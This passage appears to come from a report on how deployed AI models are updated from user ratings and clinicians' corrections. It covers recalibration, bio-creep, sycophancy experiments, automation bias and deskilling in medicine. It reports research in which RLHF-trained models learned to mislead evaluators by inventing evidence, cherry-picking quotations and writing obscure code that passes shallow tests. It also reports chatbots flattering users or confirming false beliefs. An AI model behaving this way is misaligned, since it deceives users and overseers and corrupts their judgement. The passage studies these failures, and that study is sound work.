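Adjusting the baseline is the smallest change to the model itself. Suppose only 10 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent now have the outcome. Their odds have fallen from 0.25 to 0.11, so the developer multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 0.44, which lowers a predicted risk of 50 percent to 31 percent. This leaves the AUC unchanged, and the developer needs to estimate only one number from the new data. Otokiti and colleagues generally recommend refitting the whole model only with larger samples or after a longer time, and advise against updating at all when the new sample is small.

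Sometimes the problem is in data the model has already learned from. Porter and colleagues discuss machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. A hospital might need this if patients withdraw consent or an audit finds corrupted measurements. But unlearning can also do harm. For instance, a skin-cancer model that unlearns the melanoma cases of one group of patients may become worse at detecting melanoma in others with similar skin. Porter and colleagues therefore want hospitals to handle unlearning like any other regulated update, with performance limits set in advance, subgroup checks, formal approval and a way to restore the old version.

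The weakness of this reply is that patients remain exposed to a failing model while the hospital investigates. Yousef and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance, some to trigger an investigation and others to trigger suspension if safety is at risk. That works only if somebody is monitoring the model and has enough data to distinguish a real decline from chance, which is often not the case at small hospitals.

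Davis and colleagues report that some licences forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a commercial model, and that drift has already forced at least one hospital to switch off commercial tools. A hospital with such a licence has a fixed model but cannot make reviewed updates, so it can only wait for the vendor to provide a fix or stop using the tool.

### When acceptable updates add up to a decline

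Review can let a model get worse even when each decision looks reasonable. Manufacturers often test an update for non-inferiority, which means checking that it is not worse than the existing version by more than a set margin. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 90 percent, the margin is 2 points, and each update loses 1 point. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, every update passes, but after ten updates sensitivity has fallen to 80 percent.

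Feng and colleagues call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of slightly worse drugs can each pass a comparison with the one before. FDA advises comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version, which prevents the simplest form of bio-creep. In this example, the second update would fail the comparison with the original because it would reach 88 percent, the edge of the margin.

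The original is a weak benchmark once the model has improved, though. If early updates raise sensitivity to 95 percent, six later ones can each lose a point and leave it at 89 percent. None of the six falls more than 2 points below either the previous version or the original, yet together they lower sensitivity by 6 points. A question in FDA's appendix covers comparisons with previously validated versions in general, which could catch this decline if the manufacturer includes the best of those versions.

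The standard for comparison can also change. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA requires a comparison with the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. But if FDA clears the updated version in a later submission, that version can become the standard for new devices. Small losses under each plan could then add up over several clearances, unless FDA's reviewers notice the longer trend.

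A test will also occasionally approve an unacceptable model by chance. If that risk is 2.5 percent per test and a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable models, the probability that at least one will be approved is about 40 percent.

Feng and colleagues looked for automatic approval rules that would limit both problems. One of their rules limits what they call the bad approval count, the expected number of unacceptable updates approved over the whole series. In a simple version of this idea, a manufacturer that expects to test 20 updates and will accept a total risk of 5 percent could allow each test a risk of 0.25 percent. For the alarm in the earlier example, that would roughly double the number of unstable patients needed for each test. The actual rule uses the total risk more efficiently, by checking the data as they accumulate and requiring a candidate update to pass one comparison before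 the next is tried.

In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simpler rules that did not limit the overall error. The rule based on the bad approval count controlled it, as did a second rule based on the proportion of bad approvals, and neither greatly reduced the number of good updates approved.

These guarantees hold only if the patients and the source of the data stay the same. A hospital has most reason to update a model when its patients or treatments are changing, which is when this condition fails. If new patients are easier to diagnose, for example, a worse model can score as well as the original did years earlier. Running the old and new versions on the same recent patients would make that comparison fairer, but would not help if the model in use had already changed those patients' outcomes.

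## What a rating records and who leaves it

Reviews of chatbot updates often rely partly on users' ratings to judge whether the new version is better. A thumbs-up on a piece of advice may mean that the user liked hearing it, checked it and found it correct, or followed it with good results. Most ratings come soon after the reply, when users know whether they liked the advice and may have checked some of it, but usually can't know how it will turn out.

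### Advice that agrees with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on how people respond to sycophantic advice. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

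Participants rated the validating version's replies 9 percent higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They also felt 25 percent more strongly that they had been in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The other two experiments used written dilemmas in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as that person and read a single reply. They again rated validating replies higher, and these replies affected their judgement more than in the live chats. Validating replies raised participants' sense of being right by 62 percent in one experiment and 43 percent in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50 percent of those who had read a validating reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who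 had read a critical one. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on them.

This is good evidence that ratings partly record agreement. It is less clear that the higher-rated advice in the live chats was worse, because nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts. The critical version disapproved regardless of who was at fault, so some participants may have had good reason to rate it lower. There was also no neutral adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval, but the results don't show how users would rate a balanced reply against a flattering one.

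The gap in ratings was modest, at 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Since that was a 9 percent increase, the critical version must have averaged about 5 out of 7, so people did not simply give criticism low ratings. But a small preference is enough to affect training if it is consistent, because a reward model learns which replies score higher, even by a narrow margin. Asking raters about objectivity or fairness instead might not help much, because participants were about equally likely to describe the flattering and critical versions as objective or fair.

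Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message to someone the user is dating. All three types received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, and this was true across subject areas.

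The share of thumbs up fell well below average when users appeared to have sent a message that Claude drafted or acted on its moral verdict, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it. The fall results partly from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to find these cases. The contrast still makes sense, because someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually doesn't.

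Sharma and colleagues had no record of how the same users would have rated a different reply. People who bring Claude their personal crises may rate its replies highly whatever it tells them. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of general use, Anthropic found the most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

The researchers also checked whether this bias appears in a preference model, a type of reward model that learns from comparisons between replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and selecting the replies it favoured barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Adding such standards to training may therefore weaken the bias in raw ratings, but in this test it did not lead the model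 to favour better advice.

### Errors that raters miss

People can also try to judge whether a reply is correct, regardless of how it makes them feel. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how well they do this before and after a model trains on human approval. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In one task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, so they had a stronger reason to be careful than most chatbot users do.

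The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from careful judgements of similar answers, and once with one built from the votes of ordinary users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Training made the answers and programs barely more correct in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved of them more often.

| | Questions, careful judgements | Questions, public votes | Programming |
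|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The question-answering models learned to invent evidence or pick only the quotations that supported their answer. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the tests evaluators were likely to try.

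The programming result suggests that ratings can be unreliable even where people can check the work. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had an average of 34. Wen and colleagues imitated this habit by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. After the model's training, the students' verdicts were only slightly more accurate than chance. They could have found the errors, but their usual checks were too shallow.

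The models in this study were small and are now several generations old. A developer who has all 34 tests can train on them directly and has little need for a student's opinion of the code. The result is more relevant to work without a complete set of tests, such as a summary of a long contract. Later research has examined advice that users can't check when they receive it but can judge after acting on it.

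### Ratings after the consequences

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping assistant falsely says that a particular set has it. The customer will probably be pleased with the assistant until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the customer has learned what they bought. They call this hindsight simulation because a language model generates the outcome, so no real customer has to experience it.

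During training, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy a product. The customer rates the service only after the simulation reveals whether the product meets their needs. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant on ratings that customers gave before learning the outcome.

A customer who rates immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's claims affect that prediction. Training can therefore raise ratings by making the assistant more optimistic. When the customer rates with hindsight, the outcome comes from a simulation that does not depend on the conversation. The assistant can't raise that rating by exaggerating, although the simulation may be wrong about the television.

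Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the assistant immediately, then rated it again after finding out whether anything they had bought met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The researchers also calculated each person's utility, which was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest available price.

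| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that collected only immediate ratings would have shown no real difference between the two assistants, although one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

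The experiment is an easy case for hindsight, however, because a simulation can easily look up whether a television has 8K resolution. It would have much more trouble predicting what happens to someone who leaves their partner on a chatbot's advice, and training would then favour advice that fits the simulation's assumptions. Language models also provided all the training ratings, and the human participants only tested the finished assistants.

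A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but this takes time and data. The company may have replaced the version by the time the rating arrives, as can happen when bugs in Cursor's edits surface late. Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good advice leads to success 60 percent of the time and poor advice 50 percent of the time. A developer would need about 390 delayed ratings for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 5 percent of users answer a follow-up question, the developer would have to contact about 7,800 users per version. The users who answer may also be those who feel most strongly about what happened.

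Some mistakes remain hidden even after a delay. In the human study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not get a lower second rating. Users can also keep a false belief indefinitely, as some did in the Claude conversations, and they would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again later.

### Who leaves a rating

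The scarcity of hearts on Meta AI suggests that most users never rate anything. Anthropic warns that people who rate Claude may not represent all its users, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that seem especially good or bad.

A vocal minority can therefore reverse the ranking of two replies even when everyone rates honestly. Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, and it can give either a candid or a flattering reply. Nine in ten are ordinary users, of whom 80 percent are satisfied with the candid reply and 60 percent with the flattering one. The rest are enthusiasts, of whom 20 percent are satisfied with the candid reply and 95 percent with the flattering one. Ordinary users leave a rating 1 percent of the time and enthusiasts 20 percent of the time. If 10,000 people see each reply, the invented figures give these results:

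| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 74% | 63.5% |
| Positive ratings from ordinary users | 72 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
| Positive ratings from enthusiasts | 40 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Share of all ratings that are positive | 39% | 84% |

Most users are better served by the candid reply, but training on these ratings would favour the flattering one. The enthusiasts here are 20 times as likely to leave a rating, but with these levels of satisfaction, the flattering reply would rate higher once they were about 2.4 times as likely. In the experiments with simulated gameable users, the chatbot had to work out whom to target, but here it gives everyone the same reply.

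Collecting more ratings would not help, because enthusiasts would still supply about two-thirds of them. An A/B test would not help either, because enthusiasts would dominate the ratings of both versions. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can give each rating from an ordinary user 20 times the weight of one from an enthusiast, which restores the true figures of 74 and 63.5 percent. This weighting works only if the people who rate are typical of their own group. Asking a random sample of users is more reliable, provided most of them answer.

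The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data during 2025, but they could not tell why. Better models may have given users fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 500 such complaints and 20 disempowering conversations, or 2 percent. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the 20 disempowering conversations make up 3.3 percent of the remaining 600.

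Users' standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes from people who compared replies from two anonymous models. For unchanged pairs of models, the share of votes saying that both replies were bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month for prompts in English and 2.4 points for prompts in Chinese. Redesigns of the voting page do not seem to explain the trend, because the only significant jumps after major changes were downward. At the English rate, the share would rise by 9 points in six months. A developer who compares this month's ratings with those from six months earlier could easily mistake this rise for a decline in the model. Testing both versions of a model at the same time avoids the problem, but training on ratings collected over many months does not.

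Some developers try to make up for the shortage of ratings by interpreting users' next messages. The system in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first uses a language model to judge whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reply only if it is. The model is instructed to treat sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort as unclear. This removes many false signals, including the polite goodbyes that misled Meta's training on heart reactions. But the system also learns nothing from users who leave quietly, some of whom may have left because the answer was useless.

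### Ratings in bad faith

The raters discussed so far have been sincere. Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known example of what can happen when users are not. Microsoft took it offline within a day, after users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, so it is not a clear example of training on feedback. But it showed how quickly a group of hostile users could take advantage of a system that responded to whatever the public gave it.

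Meta planned for such users when it released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. The launch paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), argues for learning from the public because conversations with paid workers are hard to collect at scale, but warns that this requires methods that withstand adversarial behaviour. Meta trained the model on successive large batches of data and did not update it during conversations, which left time to inspect the data before training on it.

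Users could give each message a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes experiments with the data from launch until 17 November 2022. Paid workers also annotated conversations. Such annotations make bad-faith ratings easier to catch, but they bring back the cost that learning from the public was meant to avoid.

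More recent research has reported that ratings from a few users can change the answers a shared model gives everyone. This is plausible partly because few people leave ratings, so a small organised group can supply a large share of the feedback.

### When ratings and results agree

Defenders of user feedback can reasonably object that flattering advice and misleading arguments are hard cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works. A thumbs-up after that records that the formula worked. The user may also notice a problem nobody else could, such as a formula that fails only on their own data.

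*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims more broadly that users' feedback contains information that language models miss. Its guidelines for annotators distinguish errors that anyone would want fixed, such as wrong arithmetic or broken code, from personal preferences, such as wanting the answer as a poem. This distinction is useful for training because a correction to the arithmetic can improve the model for everyone, while a request for a poem reflects one user's preference.

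A few studies have measured how closely ratings match results. In the programming experiment, the students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the programs were actually correct, so correctness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the verdicts (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The correlation between two students' verdicts on the same program was only a little higher, at 0.63. Such verdicts are a useful signal when averaged over many ratings, but they leave ample room for a model to learn to raise its ratings through whatever else influenced them.

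In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, immediate ratings rose with utility among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005). If the test counted each of the roughly 100 participants once, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the correlation was not significant (p = 0.47).

The two groups answered the same question about the same products, so the difference probably came from the assistants. When an assistant is truthful, a satisfied customer has usually been well served, so a high rating is evidence that the assistant helped. But an assistant trained on immediate ratings can satisfy customers without helping them. Even if ratings match results in the current version, they may not in a version trained on those ratings, so a developer would have to check again after each round of training.

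## Whether clinicians' corrections are a better guide

Clinicians seem better placed than chatbot users to supply training data. They know the subject, can examine the patient and are responsible for the result, so a doctor who corrects a wrong dose gives the developer more information than a thumbs-down would. Their checking also removes at least some errors. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent.

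But a developer who retrains a model on clinicians' responses usually has only a log of their actions, such as dismissing an alert or signing a draft. The log rarely includes their reasons.

### What the log leaves out

A doctor may override an alert because it is wrong, because the patient has refused the recommended treatment, or because alerts arrive so often that the doctor no longer reads them carefully. The last of these, known as alert fatigue, can make overrides useless for training. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct, and a tired doctor dismisses 90 percent of the alerts without reading them. The log then marks 18 of the 20 correct alerts as wrong. A model trained on these overrides learns to raise fewer alerts but doesn't learn which ones to raise, because the doctor dismisses correct and incorrect alerts at the same rate.

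Clinicians may accept an AI's suggestion out of agreement, haste or deference. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that agreeing may feel safer, since a clinician who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's assessment. Their reasons were fairly evenly divided between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A changed rating is some evidence that the AI was right if the resident looked again and saw a missed finding, but not if the resident simply trusted the AI, and the developer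 gets the same record in both cases.

Edits contain more detail, which makes them more useful but also harder to interpret. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits to notes that AI had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. Most changed clinical content; 40 percent involved tests or procedures, and 27 percent involved medication. The examples in the coding guide range from correcting the dose of an epilepsy drug to adding that it was a pleasure to see the patient. Eight trained coders agreed only moderately about what the edits changed (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so software would probably have trouble sorting them too.

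Some edits have little to do with accuracy. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example in which a doctor replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply. The doctor may have preferred a shorter message. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in hospital pilots of such drafts needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. If doctors edit almost every draft, an edit is almost no evidence that the draft contained an error.

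Clinicians also choose where to use the AI. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some limit it to the sections of a note where they consider it more reliable. The developer then gets fewer corrections for the sections where the model is less accurate.

When a radiologist changes the model's label on a scan, the new label is a less clear signal than it seems, because radiologists disagree about difficult scans and have usually seen the model's answer first. Scans that nobody relabels may cause more trouble, because the developer can't tell whether the radiologist checked the label or accepted it out of habit.

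### Deference to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement would have differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

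| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a developer used these ratings as labels, more than half of the labels on mammograms with wrong suggestions would be wrong, even if they came from the most experienced radiologists. The experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen in practice. It didn't use a real AI, and radiologists would soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 30 percent of scans.

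*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings of brain-vessel scans with and without AI, and found that the AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without the AI and only 23 percent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 percent either way. Each group made only 30 readings under each condition, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that a developer should know who supplied each label.

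Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

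That gap is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had correct advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. But the comparison group had correct advice on those three cases too, so the gap includes both the loss of good advice and the harm from bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors did a similar task, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on assessments from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues may be good for patients, but they complicate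 training because the doctors' corrections would then partly reflect the other three models' output.

One real-world trial provides useful evidence that doctors did not copy an AI's content wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose consultations a chatbot had assisted from those of doctors without it. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

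### Eight errors in 88 approved drafts

Suppose an AI drafts 100 replies to patients, 20 of which contain an error. Clinicians correct 12 and send the other eight unchanged. A system that treats silence as approval now has 88 approved drafts to learn from, and eight of them are wrong. If clinicians catch fewer errors, the system learns more of them as correct:

| Share of errors that clinicians catch | Errors corrected | Errors learned as correct | Error rate the developer sees |
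|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 18% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 12% |
| 35% | 7 | 13 | 7% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 2% |

The true error rate is 20 percent in every row. A developer who counts corrections would see an apparent improvement in the model as clinicians became less attentive.

The third row is close to doctors' performance in one experiment. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

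The example assumes that clinicians edit only errors. If they also reworded 30 of the 80 correct drafts, only 12 of the 42 edited drafts would have contained an error. A system that treated every edit as a sign of error would be wrong about the other 30.

The share of errors that clinicians catch can also fall even if they stay just as careful. *For the record* notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Suppose ten of the 20 errors are obvious, such as an impossible dose, and clinicians catch nine of them. The other ten are omissions, and clinicians catch three, which again makes 12 corrections. If retraining then removes all the obvious errors and none of the omissions, the next 100 drafts contain ten errors. Clinicians again catch three, so the share they catch falls from 60% to 30%.

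Patients now receive seven faulty replies instead of eight, which is an improvement. But corrections have fallen by 75 percent, from 12 to three, so the developer might think the model has improved far more than it has. As with feedback from other raters, training on clinicians' corrections removes only the faults that clinicians notice.

### Whether unaided skill declines

A clinician who relies on a model for years may also become worse at noticing its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps (growths in the bowel) in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent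 in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Over the same period, the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

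The patients may have differed too. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, a lower share than before the AI was introduced. Both lower figures could be because the patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. In reply to letters about the study, the researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

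A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before this period and 27.2 percent after it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI, but their results after they stopped using it did not differ significantly from their results at the start.

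The Norwegian trial was prospective and larger, so it should carry more weight, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI, though it included only six endoscopists. These studies leave it uncertain whether using AI to find polyps makes doctors worse at finding them unaided.

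In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one task less may redirect their attention to other tasks, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. They see this as harmless if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would also help a developer decide how much weight to give doctors' corrections, because a fall in unaided performance would be a reason to give them less.

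### People who learn the model's bias

Clinicians could remain skilled and attentive and still gradually come to judge cases as the model does. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this with a simple task. People saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

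The researchers trained an image model on those answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers gave the model accurate labels but changed 3 percent of them to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When the labels were random apart from the same small bias, it labelled every set "more sad". If nothing in the images predicts the label, a model will be right most often by always giving the more common answer. Clinicians' labels are much better than random, but in difficult cases where clinicians often disagree, a model could exaggerate a slight shared bias in the same way.

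A new group then judged the faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Their first answers also became more biased, even though they gave these before seeing the model's answer for that set of faces. They chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the model, 56.3 percent on average while working with it, and 61.4 percent in the final block.

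A developer who collected those first answers as independent labels would feed some of the model's bias back to it. Glickman and Sharot showed that a model can exaggerate people's bias and that people can learn the exaggerated version, but they did not train another model on the changed answers. The task was also far from medicine, because the participants had no expertise and never learned whether they were right, whereas a radiologist who sees biopsy results has a chance to correct the drift. Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate model improved people's judgements.

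### Recording the opinion first

One remedy for automation bias is to record the clinician's opinion before showing the model's output. For a random sample of patients, the software hides the output until the clinician has entered a judgement. The clinician can still change the decision after seeing the output, so the patient doesn't lose any benefit from the model. The log contains both the first opinion and the final one.

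The first opinion gives the developer a label that the model's output for that case couldn't have influenced. Comparing it with the final opinion shows how often the model changes clinicians' minds. If the hospital later learns the right answer, it can also see whether those changes were for the better. Random selection is important because clinicians who chose the cases might pick easy ones or those they already doubted.

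The time required depends on the task. Suppose a radiology department reads 200 scans a day, and entering an opinion before seeing the model's takes two extra minutes per scan. Doing this for every scan would take almost seven hours of radiologists' time a day. Doing it for 5 percent of scans would take 20 minutes a day and produce 600 first opinions in 60 working days. If the model is wrong on one scan in ten, about 60 of these opinions would be on scans it got wrong, enough to estimate how often radiologists follow its mistakes to within about 13 percentage points.

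Getting a doctor's independent opinion is harder with draft notes, because writing a full note before seeing the draft takes up the time the draft was meant to save. The doctor could save some of that time by entering only the diagnosis, medicines and planned tests before opening the draft. Urgent alerts are harder still, since waiting for an opinion could delay treatment. A hospital could instead ask clinicians for their risk estimates at a set time, such as the start of a ward round, before any alert goes off.

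A first opinion is also less independent than it looks. Besides the gradual drift Glickman and Sharot found, clinicians may try less hard when they expect help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Clinicians who never use the model would avoid both problems, but few hospitals could keep such a group for long if the model became part of normal care.

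### Corrections with an outside check

The most direct test would be to retrain a deployed model on clinicians' corrections, then measure the old and new versions against a standard that neither the model nor those clinicians had influenced. The studies of edits, mammograms and colonoscopies measured what clinicians did, but none of them retrained a model on it.

The intensive care simulations by Adam and colleagues are closer to the case of clinicians' corrections, though their corrections were artificial. In one comparison, a model had a false positive rate of 20 percent, and a random half of its false alarms were corrected before retraining. Another model had a stricter threshold, a false positive rate of 10 percent and no corrections. At the first update, about the same number of wrong labels entered each model's training data, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less over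 time. The stricter threshold had removed only false alarms with borderline scores, while the random corrections also removed some of the model's most confident mistakes.

This is encouraging for clinicians' corrections, as long as clinicians also catch the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. If they mostly question borderline scores and defer to high ones, their corrections will have much the same effect as the stricter threshold and lose much of this advantage.

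When clinicians defer to the model, an outside check can supply some of the corrections they fail to make. A second radiologist who sees neither the model's output nor the first reading can catch errors that the first one accepted, although both may miss the same error. A biopsy is better evidence because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the scan or the AI's marking looked. In colonoscopy, for example, a laboratory can examine each growth the doctor removes and show whether the AI was right to mark it.

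But biopsies cover only what somebody found suspicious enough to remove. If the AI and the doctor both miss a growth, there is no tissue to examine, and the log records a normal colonoscopy. A hospital could find some of these cases by having a second doctor review a random sample of the videos without the AI's markings.

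## When repeated updating improves a model and when it degrades it

A single update on flawed labels may do little harm, but most deployed models are updated many times. Over a series of updates, an error can shrink, level off or grow, depending mainly on how strongly each version of the model affects the data used to train the next, and on whether anyone corrects the mistakes in that data.

### Retraining as a repeated calculation

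*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining, and the paper's formal version of this is repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the data that result, finds the model with the lowest average loss (the penalty for errors) on those data, and deploys that one. In symbols:

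θₜ₊₁ = arg min_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

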